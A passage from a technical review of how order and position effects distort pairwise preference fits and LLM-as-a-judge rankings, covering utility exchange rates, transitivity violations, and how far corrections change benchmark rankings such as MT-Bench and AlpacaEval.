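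Order effects are a larger problem when they are stronger for some options than for others. Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate variance for each outcome, and these variances can absorb choices that flip when the order is swapped. This helps when only the comparisons involving one outcome have a position effect, because a larger variance for that outcome accounts for its near-even results and the means stay about right. A fit with equal variances would instead pull that outcome's mean towards the others.

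In an unfavourable case, an outcome's fitted mean becomes meaningless. Suppose a model answers A whenever a certain outcome appears, whatever the alternative. Averaged over both orders, that outcome's results are 50% against every other outcome, from the best to the worst. No single mean fits these results if the variances are equal, but a very large variance for this outcome does. With a standard deviation of 40, moving its mean by one unit changes each predicted probability by only about one percentage point. The fit still produces a mean, so a reader who sees only the means would take this outcome for an ordinary one.

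#### Exchange rates

Variances matter most when researchers use the means to calculate how much of one good a model would trade for another. Because the zero point of the utilities is arbitrary, Mazeika and colleagues don't divide one utility by another. They fit a curve for each good X,

U(N units of X) = a ln N + c

and find the quantities of two goods that have equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

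If two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e^((c₁ − c₂)/a), where c₁ and c₂ are their values of c. Shrinking every utility gap by the same factor therefore leaves the rate unchanged, but uneven shrinkage alters it. Suppose the true rate is 10 and order effects shrink the gaps between goods by 21%, as they do for small gaps when b = 1, but leave the gaps between quantities of one good intact. The estimated rate would then be about 6. If order effects instead shrank only the gaps between quantities by 21%, it would be about 18. The conversion also magnifies an error in one good's mean. With a slope of 0.5, an error of 0.5 multiplies the rate by 2.7.

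In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) estimated a similar ratio. They gave language models 240 choices between two hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and services. They then fitted a logistic model to the choices and divided each feature's coefficient by the price coefficient to get the language model's *willingness to pay* for that feature.

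Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room. A constant for position explains every choice, so the data contain no information about the coefficients, and their ratio is undefined. If these answers expressed indifference, the model would not care whether a room costs HK$1,600 or HK$3,200. The researchers dropped this model and three other small ones because the group showed strong order bias, poor fits and sometimes an apparent preference for higher prices.

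They kept three larger models and included a position constant in the fit. The constant was about 2 in favour of the first room for Llama 3.3 70B and between 2.4 and 2.9 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, while GPT-4o slightly favoured the second room. Gemini responded so strongly to price and services that position decided fewer of its choices.

Even with the constant in the fit, swapping the rooms changed some of the estimates. Llama 3.3 70B's estimated willingness to pay for a harbour view was HK$511 in one order and HK$193 in the other, and GPT-4o's was HK$116 and HK$365. Gemini's estimates were closer, at HK$264 and HK$241. A constant b would not cause such differences, so they reflect sampling error or an order effect that depends on the rooms.

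### Contradictions that remain

If order effects were the only source of inconsistency, removing them should leave choices that fit a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this with seven open models. The models compared 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people in self-driving-car dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Every pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings, with randomly chosen letters as labels.

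The test uses *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A should beat C at a rate no lower than the higher of those two. Bradley-Terry scores always satisfy this, as do Thurstone scores with equal variances. The models' choices violated it more than sampling error would explain in nearly every combination of model and task. For instance, GPT-OSS-20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

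The researchers repeated the test within each wording and each order, and the violations remained. They conclude that order effects were not the cause, but holding the order fixed doesn't remove a position effect. In each of these tests, the lower-numbered item of every pair was in the same slot. Suppose three options with scores of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 always appear in that order, and the position effect is b = 1. The first beats the second 55% of the time, the second beats the third 55%, and the third beats the first 65%. A single ranking with a constant position effect can therefore produce the cycle.

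The test on the pooled data is better evidence on this point. With both orders pooled, an option's win rate rises with its score advantage for any constant position effect b, so a constant effect can't cause violations. An effect that varies from pair to pair still could, and Yin and colleagues found that the position effect varies with quality.

Some of these violations are also consistent with the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fit, because each option has its own variance. If option A has a mean of 2 and a variance of 9, and options B and C have means of 1 and 0 and variances of one half, then A beats C only 74% of the time, while B beats C 84% of the time. That violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the means form a single ranking. But no set of means and variances can produce a true cycle, like the one with the athlete, once both orders are averaged.

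Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices mix several rankings, each consistent in itself. Their model draws one ranking for each comparison and also lets a share α of the choices be coin flips:

P(i over j) = α/2 + (1 − α) · σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The coin flips represent cases where a model declines to choose and picks at random. But a model that always takes the same slot on those pairs produces the same even split in pooled data, so α can't distinguish random picking from a position effect. On held-out pairs, the mixture predicted choices as well as or better than a single Bradley-Terry ranking in most cases, with the largest gains for the car dilemmas and the half-lives. For those tasks, a single score per option can average over conflicting rankings, even after the order effect has cancelled out.

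## How far corrections have changed rankings

In the studies that compare rankings with and without a correction for order, the correction changed the rank of few options. The best-documented change is a swap between two models that were almost tied. Using a different judge has often changed a ranking more.

### One swap on MT-Bench

The swap appears in the 65,208 verdicts that Liu and colleagues reanalysed. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) released these verdicts in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* to test a model with a separate sensitivity for each judge. The MT-Bench part has 9,706 verdicts from 20 judges on six chatbots' answers.

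Without a position term, the fit ranked Claude v1, an early Anthropic model, first and GPT-4 second. When Liu and colleagues gave each judge its own position effect, those two models swapped places and the other four stayed where they were. With only six models, that one swap raised the rank correlation with the ranking from 1,689 human votes from 0.94 to 1.00, an exact match.

GPT-4 and Claude v1 had nearly equal scores before the correction. Xu, Tan and colleagues published MT-Bench scores for all six models except Claude v1. Since the six scores sum to zero, Claude v1's must have been about 0.75, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4. Allowing for rounding, the gap was at most 0.05, a tenth of the gap in the running example.

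The human ranking of the top two models is also uncertain. If the votes were spread evenly, each pair of models received about 113, so the gap between two closely matched models has a standard error of about 0.1. The votes are enough to tell which of the top two is better only if people preferred one by clearly more than that.

### Was the order balanced?

The original MT-Bench comparisons did not balance the order in which models appeared. Katoch and colleagues found that Claude v1 appeared second far more often than first, while LLaMA-13B, the weakest of the six models, mostly appeared first. They estimated b for the average judge at −0.165, which indicates a preference for the second slot. Together, the imbalance and this preference would raise Claude v1's score in a fit that ignores position, and a correction would lower it.

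A slight imbalance in presentation order would be enough to produce a gap about the size of Claude v1's lead. When two options are nearly equal and b is small, the fitted gap shifts by about b(2q − 1), where q is the share of comparisons in which the better option comes first. With b = −0.165, a model that came second in 56% of its comparisons with an equal rival would gain 0.02.

This may not explain the swap. Xu, Tan and colleagues kept the original pairs of answers but collected new verdicts on them, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often each model came first. The explanation also depends on the direction of the bias. In the In-House dataset from the same release, 15 of 18 judges favoured the first slot. If the MT-Bench judges did the same, showing Claude v1 second would have lowered its score, and the correction should have raised it.

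Adding a position term can also change the ranking by changing how much weight each judge gets, even if the order is balanced. In a fit with judge sensitivities, each win counts in proportion to the sensitivity of the judge that awarded it. Ignoring position lowers the estimated sensitivity of a judge with a strong order effect, so adding the position term gives that judge more weight.

Suppose option A has 10 more wins than B with an unbiased judge, but 15 fewer with a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time. Both judges have a true sensitivity of 1. Without a position term, the second judge's fitted sensitivity is about 0.36, so its results get less weight and A leads by 10 − 0.36 × 15 = 4.6 weighted wins. With the term, both judges' results get full weight and B leads by 5.

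Either explanation could account for the swap between GPT-4 and Claude v1, and the published results don't separate them.

Katoch and colleagues also compared a plain Bradley-Terry ranking of MT-Bench with a corrected one. Kendall's rank correlation between the two was 0.80, which means they put one pair in ten in opposite orders. The correction also covered length and model family, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from position.

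### Which judges look insensitive

Liu and colleagues also checked whether adding the position term changed which three judges looked least sensitive.

| Dataset | Options | Judges | Verdicts | Judges in the bottom three both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-House | 45 | 18 | 35,839 | 2 |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 20 | 9,726 | 2 |
| MT-Bench | 6 | 20 | 9,706 | 1 |
| Chatbot Arena | 20 | 10 | 9,937 | 3 |

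The set changed on three of the four datasets, and most on MT-Bench, where the top two models also changed places.

On UltraFeedback, including position in the fit moved the open model Mixtral-8x7B from 19th to 15th of the 20 judges. Its sensitivity, multiplied by the typical size of the scores, rose from 0.014 to 0.604. A rule that drops the bottom three judges would therefore have removed Mixtral only because the fit left out position. On In-House, however, Mixtral's estimated sensitivity in the held-out test was zero even with its position effect included, so the low value there had another cause.

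Weighting judges differently can move candidates by several places. On Chatbot Arena, Xu, Tan and colleagues compared a fit that treats all ten judges alike with one that estimates each judge's sensitivity. Neither fit included position. With estimated sensitivities, GPT-4 rose from third to first of 20 models. The two rankings differ on 13 of the 190 pairs, and no model moved more than three places. The rank correlation with human votes rose from 0.970 to 0.995.

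But GPT-4's new lead over Claude v1 was only 0.003, and the 95% interval for each model's score was more than 0.4 wide, so the data do not establish which model was better.

The researchers also tested a pool of six weaker judges and two stronger ones on the In-House data. Estimating sensitivities raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. The reference came from the same kind of model fitted to all the data, so the comparison favours the weighted fit. Several of the weaker judges had strong order effects, so lowering their weight may have worked partly as a crude correction for position.

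### Agreement with essay grades

Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, tested the correction on student essays that people had already graded. Five language models compared 5,000 randomly drawn pairs in both orders and could declare a tie. The researchers counted a pair as a tie unless both verdicts favored the same essay.

They then trained a small neural network to score each essay. It learns from the comparisons as a Bradley-Terry model does, but calculates each score from a numerical summary of the essay's text. The table shows agreement with the human grades, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. This is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it penalises large errors more than small ones.

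| Essays | Judge | Verdicts that changed with the order | Agreement, uncorrected | Agreement, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP (US school students) | Mistral-7B | 42.8% | 0.611 | 0.617 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8% | 0.630 | 0.635 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 0.661 | 0.670 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| | GPT-4o | 10.4% | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| TOEFL11 (learners of English) | Mistral-7B | 51.4% | 0.510 | 0.536 |
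| | Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 0.628 | 0.633 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 10.5% | 0.664 | 0.658 |
| | GPT-4o | 17.0% | 0.648 | 0.645 |

Agreement rose in seven of the ten cases and fell in three. The two clear gains, 0.026 and 0.020, came from the smallest models on TOEFL11, where 39% to 51% of verdicts changed with the order. The other changes were smaller than 0.01 and may be due to chance. Choosing a different judge changed agreement more than the correction did. On TOEFL11, corrected agreement ranged from 0.536 for Mistral-7B to 0.658 for GPT-4o-mini.

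One would expect small gains from this design. The order within each pair was already random, so no essay had a systematic advantage from its position. Adding the second order mainly reduces random variation, and the neural network reduces it further by giving similar essays similar scores.

The test also can't detect whether averaging compressed the scores evenly, because Shibata and Miyamura stretched them so that the lowest and highest essays landed at the ends of the grading scale. The kappa measures agreement with the grades, so it doesn't show how many essays changed rank.

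### Both orders or one random order

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared two ways of handling order on the same answers to the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally compares each model with one fixed baseline. In the first, the judge saw each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. In the second, it saw each pair once in a random order.

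On some instructions, the judge's preferences among three models formed a cycle instead of a ranking. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, judging each pair in both orders reduced the number of cycles by 17% to 44%, depending on which three models were compared. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it raised the number slightly, from 157–166 instructions to 168–184.

The researchers attribute the difference to how strong each judge's preference remained after averaging. GPT-4-Turbo usually still clearly preferred one answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo's position bias affected at least one comparison on more than 96% of the instructions, and its averaged preferences were often close to even, so small random differences can decide the winner.

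Cycles on single instructions had little effect on the overall results. The 20 models' average win rates formed no cycles with both orders and only rare ones with one random order. Part of the improvement may come from using four calls per pair instead of one.

### Other causes of rank change

One can tell whether these changes are large by comparing them with the ranking changes that come from repeating the evaluation or using a different judge or baseline.

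*Pinned and Still Unstable* measured the first two with ten models and four judges. Its main benchmark was Arena-Hard, which has 500 user prompts and compares every model with an older version of GPT-4. Each judge repeated the whole evaluation ten times. The next table gives all the results as the share of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders.

| What changed | Benchmark | Models ranked | Pairs in the opposite order |
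|---|---|---|---|
| Position term added (Liu and colleagues) | MT-Bench | 6 | 7% |
| Position, length and family terms added (Katoch and colleagues) | MT-Bench | – | 10% |
| Judge sensitivities estimated (Xu, Tan and colleagues) | Chatbot Arena | 20 | 7% |
| Same judge, repeated (*Pinned and Still Unstable*) | Arena-Hard | 10 | 1–5% on average |
| Different judge (*Pinned and Still Unstable*) | Arena-Hard | 10 | 7–29% |
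| Different judge (*Pinned and Still Unstable*) | AlpacaEval | 10 | 2–7% |

The 7% in the first row is the smallest change possible with six models, since one swap reverses one of 15 pairs.

Rerunning the same judge usually changed its ranking little. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5's rankings differed between runs on about 1% of pairs of models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's on 5%. But some places near the top were unstable. When Sonnet 4.5's runs were compared two at a time, the set of three highest-ranked models differed in more than half of the comparisons.

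Changing the judge had the largest effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on about 13 of the 45 pairs on Arena-Hard. The baseline's answer always came first, so a constant position effect cannot explain the disagreement. The judges may have valued different qualities, or their order effects may have varied between answers. The study also cut off some long answers at 2,048 tokens, and the judges may have treated these truncated answers differently.

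The choice of prompts also limits precision. When the researchers resampled the Arena-Hard prompts, they couldn't reliably separate five to seven of the nine pairs of neighbouring models, even after removing each judge's random variation. If a correction swaps two neighbours, a different sample of prompts might therefore swap them back.

#### A different baseline

Xu, Ruis and colleagues used each of their 20 models in turn as the baseline, always averaging over both orders. 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in a given pair of rankings.

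These figures may reflect only small changes in order. If 39% of 20 models change rank, about eight models move. Four swaps between neighbours could produce that, which is about 2% of the 190 pairs. The paper's example involves close scores. Against Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o won 68% of comparisons and GPT-4-Turbo won 67%. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%.

If each model had a single score and b were constant, averaging over both orders would give the same expected ranking with any baseline. The differences must come from sampling error, from order effects that vary between pairs, or from preferences that a single score can't describe.

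AlpacaEval compares each model with a single baseline. Comparing every model with every other one and fitting a Bradley-Terry model removes the need to choose a baseline, and it reduced the number of pairs of models ranked in the opposite order to Chatbot Arena's human ranking from about 35 to 30. Correcting AlpacaEval's own ranking for answer length reduced that number from 35 to 17, so length mattered much more on this benchmark than the choice between one baseline and a full tournament.

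### When a correction can change the ranking

Some corrections cannot change the ranking at all if a single judge must choose a winner and compares every pair equally often in both orders. Averaging ranks the options by their total wins, as explained earlier, and so does half credit. The same holds for a fit that estimates b. With n verdicts per pair in each order, its scores must satisfy

Wᵢ = n · Σⱼ [ σ(sᵢ − sⱼ + b) + σ(sᵢ − sⱼ − b) ]

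where Wᵢ is option *i*'s actual number of wins. For any b, an option with a higher score has a higher total on the right, so the option with the most wins gets the highest score. Averaging, half credit and a position term therefore give the same ranking of the same verdicts, and differ only in the spread of the scores or in their error bars.

Dropping order-inconsistent pairs can change the ranking, because some pairs of options then contribute more comparisons than others. It did not change the ranking in the experiment by Wang, Yuan and colleagues.

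By the approximation above, two options change places when the order imbalance favours the worse one and |b| · |2q − 1| is larger than their true gap. In the running example, this happens when the better option comes first in fewer than 25% of comparisons, close to the exact figure of 28%. With a gap of 0.05 and b = 1, a much smaller imbalance would reverse them, since the better option would have to come first in fewer than about 47% of comparisons.

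When one model is much better than another, their ranking can stay the same even if one of them is always shown first. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, two judges compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with the smaller Flash-Lite on 80 prompts, first with one model always in the first slot and then with the other always there. The same model won all ten runs, with both judges and in both orders.

When the order is balanced, correcting for order effects can still change the rankings if some pairs are missing or if judges with different order effects disagree about which option is better.

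On this reasoning, the largest ranking changes are likely to be on datasets other than MT-Bench, which has only six candidates and about 32 verdicts per judge for each pair. Each judge gives about five verdicts per pair in Chatbot Arena, four in UltraFeedback and two in In-House, so those rankings depend more on indirect comparisons. Liu and colleagues report how the judges' sensitivities changed on those three datasets, but not how the candidates' ranks did.

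There is also little direct evidence on how the corrections compare. Liu and colleagues tested averaging only for its effect on judge sensitivity. Shibata and Miyamura tested only one rule for ties. Mazeika and colleagues reported how averaging affected predictions, but not how far it moved any outcome's Thurstone utility.

None of these studies compares the rankings produced by applying averaging, half credit, dropping and a position term to the same verdicts. The In-House data would allow this test, since 22,816 of its verdicts come from pairs of answers that the same judge compared in both orders.
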